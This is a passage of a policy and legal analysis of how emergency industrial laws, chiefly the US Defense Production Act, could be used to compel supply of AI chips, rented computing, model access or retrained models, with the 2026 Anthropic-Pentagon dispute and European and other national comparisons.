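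Karremans argues that without his order, Europe would soon have lost its last capacity to make this type of chip. The court found well-founded reasons to doubt that Nexperia was under proper management, which supports part of his account. But the Dutch intervention also led to a shortage of the chips it was meant to secure. When members of parliament asked whether he had expected disruption from the Chinese plants, Karremans said he had considered the possible consequences but would not go into detail.

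It is hard to tell how much of the shortage the order caused, because China acted after both the order and Zhang's first suspension. The dispute continued after Karremans suspended the order, which suggests that control of the company mattered more to Wingtech than the order did. The court's measures might have been enough without the order, but Karremans could not count on them on 30 September because the directors had not yet filed their petition. The order could keep factories in Europe, but it could not make China release finished chips, a weakness that also matters for AI chips packaged abroad.

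### Britain's directions to a steelworks

The British government had even less time in April 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe and had stopped ordering enough raw material to keep them going. A blast furnace that cools down may never work again. Parliament met on Saturday, 12 April, to consider the government's bill (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 2025), and the bill became law the same day.

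The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* applies when a minister believes that a steelmaker has stopped or may stop using certain assets in England, and considers it in the public interest to keep them in use. The Act has no expiry date, and the minister does not have to declare an emergency or show a connection with defence.

Once these conditions are met, the minister can direct the company to use its assets in a particular way, sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or refrain from starting insolvency proceedings. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, officials can enter the site by force and do anything the company could do to keep the assets running. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

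The British Act is narrower than the American allocation power, because it covers only the steel industry in one part of the country. It is also more intrusive for the firm, because a minister can take over a mill's management, whereas an American set-aside limits what the mill can do with some of its output. But the Act does not let the minister decide who gets the steel.

The rules on money favour the government. If officials take control and spend £50 million on coking coal and wages, they can recover all of it from the steelmaker or other companies in its group. If the company loses £50 million by keeping its furnaces running under a direction, the minister may compensate it but does not have to. People who obey a direction are protected from lawsuits, much as suppliers are under section 707 of the American Act.

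The Department for Business and Trade's ministerial statement *British Steel* (2026) explains the Act as a response to the risk that owners in financial trouble could close major steelworks in an unmanaged way and permanently destroy capacity. That risk is a strong argument for acting quickly but a weaker one for powers with no time limit, because a direction does not make a loss-making plant profitable.

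British Steel kept losing money, and talks with Jingye failed. Parliament then passed a nationalisation act, and the company entered public ownership on 16 July 2026, according to Railway Pro's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry* (2026). The directions had kept the plant open for 15 months while the government looked for another solution.

In a Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *British Steel*, a minister said that an independent valuer would decide what compensation was due and that it "could be nil". Jingye insists on payment for all its losses (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*). Jingye has an obvious interest in saying that foreign investors will stay away, but investors can see from the 2025 Act that ministers can make them run a plant at a loss without having to compensate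 them.

### The European Union's priority-rated orders

The European Union has adopted a version of the rated order but can use it only after formally declaring a crisis. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must first activate a "crisis stage" by qualified majority on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission has to show that serious disruption is causing significant chip shortages that prevent critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products. The Council can activate the stage for up to 12 months at a time.

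The Commission may then require a chipmaker to accept an order for crisis-relevant products and put it ahead of other work, at a fair and reasonable price. Compliance protects the firm from claims for breaking other contracts. The Commission can impose these orders only on factories that have accepted the possibility in return for a special legal status or public support, whereas American ratings do not depend on such consent.

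A firm can ask the Commission to reconsider if it lacks the capacity to fill the order, even with priority, or if the order would impose an unreasonable economic burden and particular hardship. If the firm ignores the order deliberately or through gross negligence, the Commission can charge it up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover for each working day. For a company with sales of €3.65 billion a year, that is up to €150,000 a day. This is much more than the single $10,000 fine under the American Act, though that Act also allows prison.

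The Council did not activate the crisis stage during the Nexperia shortage in 2025. Priority orders would probably have helped little, because the chips were held up in China, outside the Commission's jurisdiction. Nexperia was also unlikely to receive one, since Germany had excluded it from subsidy programmes. In November 2025 the Dutch government (2025) listed a revised EU Chips Act, known as Chips Act 2.0, among the ways to prevent similar disruptions. Making priority orders easier to issue would not alone secure chips held up outside the EU.

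The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers crises that disrupt trade and supply within the Union. It excludes some goods that have their own rules, including semiconductors, medicines and energy products. The Council must activate an "emergency mode" before the Commission can send a firm a priority-rated request. The firm may refuse if it gives its reasons. If it accepts, it must fulfil the request ahead of its other contracts, and the Commission can fine it if it fails to do so.

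The European Defence Industry Programme, which the EU adopted in December 2025, has two crisis stages. One is for shortages of components and materials that defence manufacturers need, and the other is for shortages of defence products themselves during a security crisis. The Council must activate each stage. As under the Chips Act, a firm can object that it lacks capacity or would bear an unreasonable burden, and deliberate disobedience can lead to fines.

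All three laws deal only with priority, and none gives the Commission an allocation power.

### Other national laws

Germany's Economic Security Act, from the 1960s, is much closer to American allocation. It lets the government regulate the production, delivery and distribution of goods to supply the population and the armed forces. Under the German constitution, the government can apply such rules only if parliament has declared a state of tension or defence or has given special consent, or if a decision within the NATO alliance permits it. A separate energy security law does not require parliament to declare an emergency. In September 2022 the government used it to protect fuel supplies by putting the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under state trusteeship.

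France's military planning law of August 2023 loosened the rules on requisition. The government can now requisition people, goods and services by decree when a present or foreseeable threat endangers, for example, activities essential to the nation or the protection of the population. It pays compensation for direct and certain material loss. The law also lets officials order defence firms to build up stocks and to carry out defence contracts ahead of civilian ones. In March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, said he did not rule out requisitions if missile production stayed too slow.

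Canada's Defence Production Act also applies in peacetime. It requires the responsible minister to "mobilize, conserve and coordinate" industrial facilities for defence supplies, but in practice it is mainly a purchasing law. A separate law, the Emergencies Act of 1988, lets the government regulate the distribution of essential goods, but the government must first declare an emergency and must compensate people who suffer losses.

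Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 relies mostly on money. The government designates critical products, including semiconductors, and supports companies with approved plans to secure supplies of them. It can ask firms for information but has no general power to tell them whom to supply. A law passed during the 1973 oil crisis gives it stronger powers, which it used in March 2020 to make companies sell masks to the state. The state then sent the masks to parts of Hokkaido with many COVID-19 cases. Of the peacetime cases outside the United States described here, this comes closest to allocation, because officials chose where scarce goods would go.

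China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives the state broad power to requisition civilian resources and control industries, but only after the national legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation. The state must return what it requisitions if it can, and compensate owners for direct losses. Some duties apply in peacetime, such as keeping reserves and preparing selected firms to switch to military production. An export control was enough for China to put pressure on Nexperia's customers without using this law.

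### Which governments need a declared crisis

The European Union, Germany and China require a formal decision that a crisis exists before they use their main powers over industry, and Canada requires one before it uses its power over distribution. In the Netherlands, Britain and France, a minister or the government can act on their own judgement, as the American President can under section 101(a).

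To make a declaration, a government must explain itself and win the agreement of others, which takes time and makes secrecy difficult. Karremans told only a small circle before his order because he feared that wider knowledge would speed up the transfers he wanted to stop. He could hardly have kept the matter quiet during a vote among 27 governments. The need for speed and secrecy is a good reason to let ministers freeze a company's assets at short notice. It is a weaker reason to let them divide a market, because that lasts for months and affects firms that have done nothing wrong.

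| Law | Trigger | What it can command | Compensation | Peacetime use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Minister's judgement, to prepare for emergencies | Keep, change or maintain goods | Required by the 1952 text | Nexperia, 2025 |
| British steel act | Plant at risk and public interest | Run the plant; state control if the firm disobeys | At ministers' discretion | British Steel, 2025–26 |
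| EU Chips Act | Crisis stage activated by the Council | Priority for orders | Fair price | Not used in the Nexperia shortage |
| German Economic Security Act | State of tension or defence, special consent or alliance decision | Production and distribution | For expropriation | None known |
| French law of 2023 | Threat for requisition; defence need for priority | Requisition, stocks, priority | Direct material loss | Threatened in 2024 |
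| Canadian Defence Production Act | None | Mainly government purchasing | Contract price | Routine |
| Japanese Economic Security Promotion Act | Product designated as critical | Mainly information | Subsidies for approved plans | Yes, mainly subsidies |
| Chinese mobilisation law | Mobilisation decision | Requisition and control of industry | Direct losses | Preparation only |

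## Whether the law reaches chips, computing capacity and AI models

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act covers "materials, services, and facilities" and mentions neither computers nor AI. Baker concludes that the Act still applies to the whole group of technologies known as AI, and the Act's definitions support him for most of those technologies. The definitions are so broad that it is often harder to decide which one applies than whether any does. The choice affects what officials must do before they act, because the requirement to find scarcity applies only to control of a "material".

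Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, materials include any raw material, commodity, component, product or item of supply, along with technical information or services "ancillary to the use" of these. Services include any effort needed to develop, produce, deliver or use an industrial resource, or needed for other national defence programmes. Facilities include all types of buildings except farms, places of worship and private homes. They also include services relating to the use of those buildings.

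| | Likely category | Orders the government could issue | Scarcity finding | Legal footing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chip | Material | Rated order or any allocation order | Needed to control the market | Strong |
| Data centre | Facility | Rated lease or building contract; directive on its use | Probably not needed | Strong for ratings, fair for directives |
| Hour of rented computing | Service | Rated order or set-aside | Probably not needed, but arguable | Strong for ratings, fair for set-asides |
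| Access to a model through its ordinary interface | Service | Rated order or set-aside | Probably not needed | Strong on the firm's usual terms |
| Model weights | Unclear, perhaps a product | Rated order, if the firm already supplies them | Needed to control the market, if they are a material | Weak for most closed models |

### Chips and data centres

An AI chip is plainly a material, since it is a component and a product. The Defense Department can rate orders for chips as it would orders for valves, and Commerce could make a supplier set aside part of next quarter's deliveries. Baker suggests that as firms turn to chips designed for particular products, the government might also prioritise and allocate the capacity to make general-purpose ones.

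If Commerce divided the country's AI chips among the armed forces, cloud companies and universities, the President would have to make the scarcity finding. Officials would be wise to get that finding even for an order to Nvidia alone. Nvidia sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, so dividing its output would raise the same problem as dividing the output of the only American phosphorus producer.

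An order to Nvidia could change which customers got its chips but would do less to increase the total supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, largely in Taiwan, where American ratings have no legal force.

Some cloud companies design chips for their own data centres. The regulation's own-use exemption would let them refuse rated orders for chips they have not recently supplied to anyone else (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). The allocation rules have no such exemption, so Commerce could direct a company to use its chips for a stated defence purpose. Commerce could not take the chips and give them to someone else, because that would be requisition, which the Act no longer allows.

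A data centre is a building, so it counts as a facility. Agencies can give a priority rating to a contract to build one or to lease space in one. The allocation power also covers the facility itself, so Commerce could direct an operator to turn over one hall to a defence programme. Such an order would probably not need the scarcity finding, even if it covered every data centre in the country. Customers could object that by controlling the buildings, Commerce was controlling the distribution of the chips inside them. The objection is weak if the chips stay in place and the owner keeps them.

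Data centres also need a lot of electricity, and Baker imagines an emergency in which the government uses the Act to direct power to them. He links this to section 101(c), but that section is for maximising energy supplies. Moving power from a factory to a data centre does not increase the supply, so section 101(a) would be a better basis.

### Rented computing and access to models

Computing capacity for AI, or compute, is harder to classify because an hour of it fits all three definitions. Running servers for a customer is a service because it is an effort needed to use an industrial resource. It also falls within "facilities" because it relates to the use of a building, and it could fall within "materials" because it is arguably ancillary to the use of chips. A cloud company could therefore hardly claim that the Act does not cover its business. Agencies already regularly use priority ratings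 to buy software and IT services, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The choice of definition can determine whether Commerce needs to make a scarcity finding. Suppose American cloud companies have a million AI chips for rent and chip suppliers will deliver another 200,000 this year. If Commerce ordered the suppliers to send 60% of the new chips to defence contractors, it would control the distribution of 120,000 chips and would need the finding. If it ordered the cloud companies to reserve 60% of their existing chip-hours for defence, it would control the use of 600,000 chips but, on a plain reading, would need no finding because it would be allocating a service.

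A customer has a better argument against that reading for chip rental than for refrigerated trucking, because someone who rents a chip for an hour is paying almost entirely to use a material. The government could reply that the rental is the main thing the cloud company sells, so it isn't ancillary to anything. A court would probably accept this, since Congress lists services separately, but the risk of losing is high enough that officials planning to divide the whole market should get the finding.

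AI developers that use all their computing capacity themselves have more protection from rated orders than cloud companies do. A developer that has not rented out any capacity could refuse a rated order for raw computing because it does not provide that service. If it had rented out a fifth of its capacity over the past two years, it would probably have to accept rated orders for up to a fifth. Commerce could use a set-aside to reach the rest if it could show that rated orders were not enough.

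Access to a model through its ordinary interface is the easiest case for a priority order. As Rozenshtein puts it, the government gets the same product as everyone else but gets it first. This authority is well established, provided the agency accepts the developer's usual terms.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The government does not need an order to get weights that the developer has published, because anyone can download them. If the developer keeps them secret, an order for a copy has the weakest legal basis of anything in the table.

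An AI model's weights could count as a product, or perhaps as technical information. The second category fits poorly because it seems to cover only information ancillary to the use of an article, such as a machine's manual, and weights do not explain how to use chips.

Even if weights are a product, a developer could refuse a rated order for them because it has never supplied them or because it keeps them for its own use. The government would have a better case against a developer that lets outside cloud companies host its model, because it could argue that the developer already supplies the weights. The developer would answer that it supplies only access to the model.

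An allocation order would avoid those grounds for refusal, but it might not cover a file, because allocating normally means dividing a limited supply and copying a file does not divide anything. An order to hand over a permanent copy looks more like requisition. The government would probably also have to pay for the copy, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

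### The Biden administration's reporting rule

Before 2026, the government used the Act on AI developers mainly to require reports. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to report on the models' training, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII, not on Title I. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

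That month Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that Biden had exceeded his powers under the Act. She accepts that the power to gather information is broadly worded, but says it covers only information needed to administer the Act or to study whether industry can support the national defence. In her view, the Act is about securing supplies of critical goods, while the order dealt with discrimination, the labelling of AI-generated content and lost jobs. She adds that AI was not in short supply, citing more than $214 billion of revenue in the year after the order.

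Mehra thinks the President could impose a narrower rule requiring companies to disclose security weaknesses if he tied it to a specific foreign threat and a concrete defence need. She takes this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision on a president's powers over government purchasing.

Baker gives the best reply, although he wrote in 2021, before the order. He calls the information power clearly written and strong, and proposes using it to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs. He expects controversy if officials use it on companies outside the traditional defence industry. When he wrote, the Commerce Department had not published an assessment of the American AI industry since 1994.

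For section 4.2 itself, Baker's view is more convincing. What companies are training, and how well they protect it, is relevant to whether industry can support the national defence. Mehra's examples of labelling and social harm come mostly from the order's opening statements of purpose, not from the reporting requirement. Her revenue figure is also weak evidence, because sellers can earn record revenue during a shortage. She is right that models are not scarce in the way steel is, since a developer can copy one at almost no cost, but the computing capacity to run them is scarce.

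Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not reach AI at all. The order is still a weak precedent for compelled supply, because it only required companies to provide information, and no court ruled on that use of the Act before Trump rescinded the order.

### The threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and threatened to use the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein inferred from news reports that Hegseth meant Title I.

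Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put standard "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

The Pentagon held that the law, not the supplier, should determine how the armed forces use a product they buy. Its officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate terms for military decisions. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

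Hegseth had also described Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which Rozenshtein finds hard to reconcile with the claim that the government had to have its technology. Both claims can be true, since depending on an essential supplier that may refuse an order is a risk. But the first is a reason to remove the company's product from government systems and the second is a reason to compel the company to supply it, and the government cannot sensibly do both.

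After Anthropic kept its limits, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its technology. Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The government does not appear to have issued any order to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein had warned that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour, but Anthropic did not give way.

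### The reported discussions about Nvidia

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later. The *Washington Post* then reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed threatening to use the Act to press Nvidia's board to bring Huang back. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026). A Pentagon official told Cook that the conversations "never happened", and President Trump said that he had persuaded the board himself. Neither account includes an order under the Act, and it is unclear whether the board ever heard of such a threat.

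The Act would not have let the government reinstate Huang. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the President cannot use the Act to make personnel changes at a private company. The priority power excludes employment contracts, and choosing a chief executive is not an allocation of materials, services or facilities. The British steel act, by contrast, lets a minister direct a steelmaker to appoint officers.

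The pressure would have had to come from orders for chips. An unnamed official told the *Post* that the government could use the law to make Nvidia do more military work, at the expense of its profits. The government could rate orders for chips Nvidia already sells, but it would have to pay Nvidia's normal prices, so the loss per chip might be small. The greater harm would be to Nvidia's relations with the customers who had to wait. Nvidia could refuse a rated order for special military products it does not make, unless Commerce directed otherwise.

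Nvidia could also argue that an order meant to influence its board did not promote the national defence. Courts would usually defer to the President's judgement on that, but a record of officials discussing a chief executive's job would make the order harder to defend.

### Supplying a model without its usage limits

The dispute with Anthropic left open whether the government could have forced the company to supply Claude without its contractual limits. The argument that it could runs as follows:

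1. The military programme that would use the model promotes the national defence.
2. The President may require a capable firm to accept a new order, as well as to fill existing orders first.
3. A model without usage limits is the same product as the model with them.
4. The government may therefore require the firm to supply that product on the government's terms.
5. Nothing in the Constitution forbids this.

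The programme's connection to defence would be hard to contest. It is less certain that the President can require a firm to accept a new order. Baker finds the text ambiguous because it refers to performance "under" contracts, which could mean only existing ones, but also to "acceptance" of contracts. The regulation has long required suppliers to accept rated orders, though, and a court would probably follow it. Hegseth would have needed a new order, because rating the existing contract would only have given the Pentagon faster access on the agreed terms, including the limits.

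The parties would disagree most about whether Claude without the contractual limits is the same product. Rozenshtein expects the government to argue that Claude has the same weights and capabilities with or without the contract terms. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version without them. A developer that had waived its limits for another customer could hardly claim that it did not supply an unrestricted version.

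A developer that imposes the same limits on every customer would, however, have a ground to refuse a priority order whether those limits are part of the product or only contract terms. It could say that it does not supply the item ordered in the first case, and that the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale" in the second. The Commerce Department can direct a supplier to accept the order anyway, so Hegseth would have needed the Commerce Secretary's help, and the dispute would then be about what the statute allows.

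The government would do better to rely on the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate. He could try to make "any lawful use" one of those conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the statute's broad wording arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher he cites, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Baker calls the wording close to "breathtaking" but stresses that nobody has had reason to test what "conditions" means. He wants the Justice Department and Congress to settle the question before a crisis.

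Rozenshtein does not discuss two further obstacles. The first is that Commerce's rules reserve allocation for shortages that ratings cannot handle without severe disruption. The Energy Department's version of the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, describes this as the policy of the whole federal government. Anthropic had enough capacity to serve the Pentagon, but the two sides disagreed about terms, and an official would have had trouble describing that as insufficient supply. The second obstacle is that the power to allocate AI services belongs to Commerce, because the Defense Secretary's allocation authority covers only water.

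A president could remove both obstacles by changing the delegation and the rules, so the obstacles would delay an order more than prevent it. The word "allocate" is a more lasting obstacle because it is in the statute. A court could read "conditions" to mean conditions on how officials share out a limited supply, such as a ban on hoarding it. On that reading, the President could not use the allocation power just to rewrite a contract he disliked.

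The FBI's dispute with Apple in 2015 and 2016, over orders to help unlock iPhones, offers little support to a developer resisting an order to drop a contract term. The government wanted Apple to write new software, whereas dropping a term does not require the developer to build anything. The First Amendment argument is also fairly weak, because a limit on what a customer may do with a service is mainly a rule about conduct. The developer could still publicly oppose the military's use of its model.

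A priority order to supply a model without limits would probably fail unless Commerce overrode the usual grounds for refusal. A properly prepared allocation order would be a much closer case. I would be surprised if either gave the Pentagon everything it wanted, because removing a contract term does not change how the model behaves.

 A model trained to refuse certain tasks would go on refusing them.

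### Retraining a model

To change that behaviour, the government would have to make the developer retrain the model. The argument for this power needs more steps that are open to dispute:

1. The President may require a firm to make something it does not normally make, if it is capable of doing so.
2. Retraining a model is a service that the Act covers.
3. Alternatively, retraining is a condition the President may attach when he allocates the developer's existing services.
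4. Forcing the developer to change its model does not violate the First Amendment.

The government's best textual support for a power to demand new products is the phrase "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" in the U.S. Code, since a firm can be capable of making something it has never sold. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seem to read the phrase this way. He thinks Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant one. The pandemic did not settle whether the government has this power, because the carmakers' partners already knew how to make ventilators.

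Rozenshtein agrees with Baker on this point. He thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model offered under different contract terms. He also thinks the major questions doctrine makes the government's case harder. The regulation's exemption for items a firm does not supply also favours the developer, at least until Commerce overrides it.

The government could argue that retraining a model is a covered service because services include the "development" of a critical technology item. The President would first have to designate the technology as essential to the national defence. The definition of such an item covers only "materials", so the government would also have to argue that a model is a material. That would strengthen the case for requiring a scarcity finding if the government later tried to control the market for models.

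Even then, the government would have shown only that the Act covers this kind of work, not that the developer does it for customers. A company that sells custom training would be in a weaker position than one that does not. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models built for American national security customers, so it could not easily claim that it never adapts Claude for the government. It could still say that it had never sold the removal of these particular safeguards.

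Although Mehra criticises broad readings of the Act, she would let the President require developers to train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defence networks. She does not identify the section that would authorise this. If Title I allowed the government to order that training, it would be hard to find anything in the statute that forbade an order to remove a safeguard.

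The government has a weaker case for using the phrase "upon such conditions" to require retraining than to set contract terms. A condition normally governs how someone supplies or uses an existing product. If it could also require the supplier to remake the product, officials could get almost any new product by calling it a condition, and the exemption for items a firm does not supply would have little effect.

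The Apple dispute is more relevant to retraining, because both involve an order to write or change software against the company's wishes. In one of the cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused the FBI's request, concluding that the government sought an authority that "Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein points out that the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in courts' procedures, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the President compel production. The government would therefore have a stronger case than the FBI did, but a court might still refuse to extend the power to an order so contrary to the company's own product.

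Baker, by contrast, sees the same dispute as a warning against settling such questions through litigation in a crisis, when the government is more likely to overreach. He would prefer Congress to clarify the law beforehand.

The First Amendment argument is also stronger against retraining. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove a model's safeguards could force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic decisions about what to show people are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government could answer that it was ordering a tool for its own staff, and that nobody would mistake the output for Anthropic's opinions. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. Baker had listed free speech among the likely challenges to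 using the Act on AI, along with claims under the Fourth and Fifth Amendments.

An order to retrain a model therefore has a much weaker legal basis than an order to supply one without usage limits. The law also excludes employment contracts, so an order could bind the company but could not make its researchers stay and do the work.

A developer that received either order would have to decide quickly whether to comply, because wilful disobedience is a crime. Bullock expects that it would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. This approach would work better for an order about contract terms, because the developer could restore the terms if it won. If the developer had already handed over a retrained model, winning later might not get the model back, so it would need the court to act before the training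 was finished.

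## Whether computing capacity should be allocated

The government has a stronger legal basis for requiring companies to supply chips and rented computing than for requiring them to change a model. Whether it should allocate computing capacity depends on what the capacity is for. The published proposals have very different purposes, and most need only priority orders or money.

### What each proposal needs

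In the main military proposal, Baker suggests that the government could give its own needs priority in cloud computing, either routinely or in a crisis. He would reserve the allocation power for emergencies, such as a war or an AI breakthrough that gave another country a decisive security advantage.

He also describes a milder method, "soft" allocation, in which officials use priority orders to steer materials where they want them. He thinks the Biden administration got many, perhaps most, of the results it wanted for vaccines this way. For compute, this would mean first giving the Pentagon's cloud contracts priority ratings and turning to a set-aside only if that failed.

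*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes that the government itself own computing capacity. The government would buy AI chips with Title III money, use priority orders to get them ahead of other buyers, and run them as a public cloud, at first mainly for agencies and later for researchers too. The plan does not need allocation, and its main aim is to loosen the hold of a few companies on AI infrastructure.

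The cloud would be fairly small. Congress put $588 million into the Act's fund in fiscal 2024, and Dodge puts the price of Nvidia's H100 chip at up to $30,000. At that price, the whole sum would have bought about 19,600 chips, with nothing left for buildings, networking or power. Title III purchases above $50 million, enough for about 1,700 of these chips, need an act of Congress unless the President waives the limit. Dodge wants Congress to raise the limits. H.R. 7688 would do much of this by raising the cap on the fund's unspent balance from $750 million to $2 billion and dropping the requirement for an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

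Dodge admits that priority orders for the cloud could displace important private uses of scarce chips. A cloud meant to increase competition is also hard to describe as a defence programme, although he argues that cloud computing counts as critical infrastructure.

In 2025, two think tanks, the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Foundation for American Innovation, responded to a government request for ideas on AI policy by proposing to use the Act to build data centres faster. IFP would use priority orders to get gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment to "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends using Title I to speed up production of data-centre parts. Both also propose lending under Title III.

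Giving some orders priority would not increase the supply of transformers, and the government has so far preferred to spend money on the grid. For example, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the Energy Department drew on the Act's funds in October 2026 to get more out of the existing grid as a Biden-era grant ran out.

Priority for data centres could hurt the defence industry. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) examines PJM, the electricity market that covers 13 states and the District of Columbia. The region has half the country's aluminium capacity and 31% of its steel capacity. Developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres there, equal to about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. A munitions plant that needs to expand may need the same transformer as a data centre, and if both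 have DO ratings, the plant could wait behind the data centre.

IFP also wants more computing for work on trustworthy AI. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme run with private companies, has given computing time to projects on trustworthiness and reliability. IFP would expand it to host open models at little or no cost to their developers. The expansion would require money or donated computing, but no company would have to turn customers away.

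A government that wanted to slow AI development would have to limit how much compute a developer could use for training, through an allotment or a directive. Money and priority orders would not work, because both help a buyer get more compute. Officials would also have to explain how holding back American developers promotes the national defence. They could argue that a dangerous model would threaten critical infrastructure. Even so, a limit meant to last for years should have its own statute, with published thresholds and a regulator.

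| Purpose | Proposed by | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military access in a crisis | Baker | Priority orders first; allocation if they fail |
| Public cloud | Dodge | Money and priority orders |
| Turbines, transformers and other parts | IFP, Foundation for American Innovation | Priority orders and loans |
| Research on reliable AI | IFP | Money or donated computing |
| Slower AI development | – | Allocation, or preferably a new law |

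### The case for allocating compute

The military case is the most serious argument for allocation, and it rests on four premises:

1. Compute is scarce.
2. The armed forces need a substantial share of it.
3. Buying it, even with priority orders, would take too long.
4. The government could divide the supply competently.

Rental prices give some support to the claim of scarcity. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). In the last week of November, the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 4.7% to $9.52 (EconoTimes, 2026, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*).

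The consultancy 451 Research estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to run the AI servers due to ship by then, according to a Taiwanese news report (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). This suggests a shortage of buildings and power, which allocating chips would not relieve.

Other prices have fallen. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that companies paid 41% less for AI tokens, the pieces of text that models process, in September than in March. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. It also finds that use of AI has surged while growth in spending has slowed sharply. Cheap tokens are weak evidence that chips are plentiful, because a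 more efficient model can process more tokens on the same chip.

The rental market provides better evidence. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic is handing back rented chips and that SpaceX has cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. He expects new American restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips to free more capacity in the short term.

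At the end of 2026, compute is expensive but not scarce in the way copper was in 1951, since a buyer with enough money can probably get it. A war or blockade that cut off TSMC's factories in Taiwan could change that within weeks. The chips already in data centres would then be nearly all that anyone could use for years, and the case for allocating them would be much stronger than it is now.

The armed forces need some compute. Federal spending on AI reached $4.6 billion in 2023, according to Dodge, and the Defense Department initiated nearly all of it. But the proposals give no estimate of how much compute the military would need in a war. If it needed only a few per cent of the country's chips, rated orders would probably be enough.

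Speed of access is a better argument for allocating computing capacity than quantity. Chip-rental companies sign up large customers in advance and borrow against those contracts, so a new customer who needs 10,000 connected chips next week may find none available at a reasonable price. A rated order would require a cloud company to make room for that customer. A set-aside could reserve the chips beforehand, and could also apply to developers that don't rent out their chips.

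Neither kind of order makes a commercial data centre fit for classified work. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests using emergency powers to build secure data centres for the Defense Department, which would meet that need better.

The government is probably least ready to divide the supply. Officials would have to know who holds which chips, where they are, and what work would stop if the chips were moved. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that the government use the Act's information power to give a new government operations centre up-to-date reports from leading AI companies. That would help, but the centre would also need data from cloud companies that don't develop leading models.

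Procedure is less of a problem because Commerce already has allocation rules that could apply to compute, and other agencies can copy them. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), due for publication on 4 December, adapts the Energy Department's rules with minor edits. But FEMA's experience in 2020 suggests that writing rules is much easier than finding enough people and data to apply them.

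### Reserving a tenth of a cluster

Suppose Commerce orders the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster to reserve 10% of it for defence for 90 days. The order would cover 10,000 chips for 2,160 hours each, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Their value depends heavily on the chip model. The H100 prices below come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

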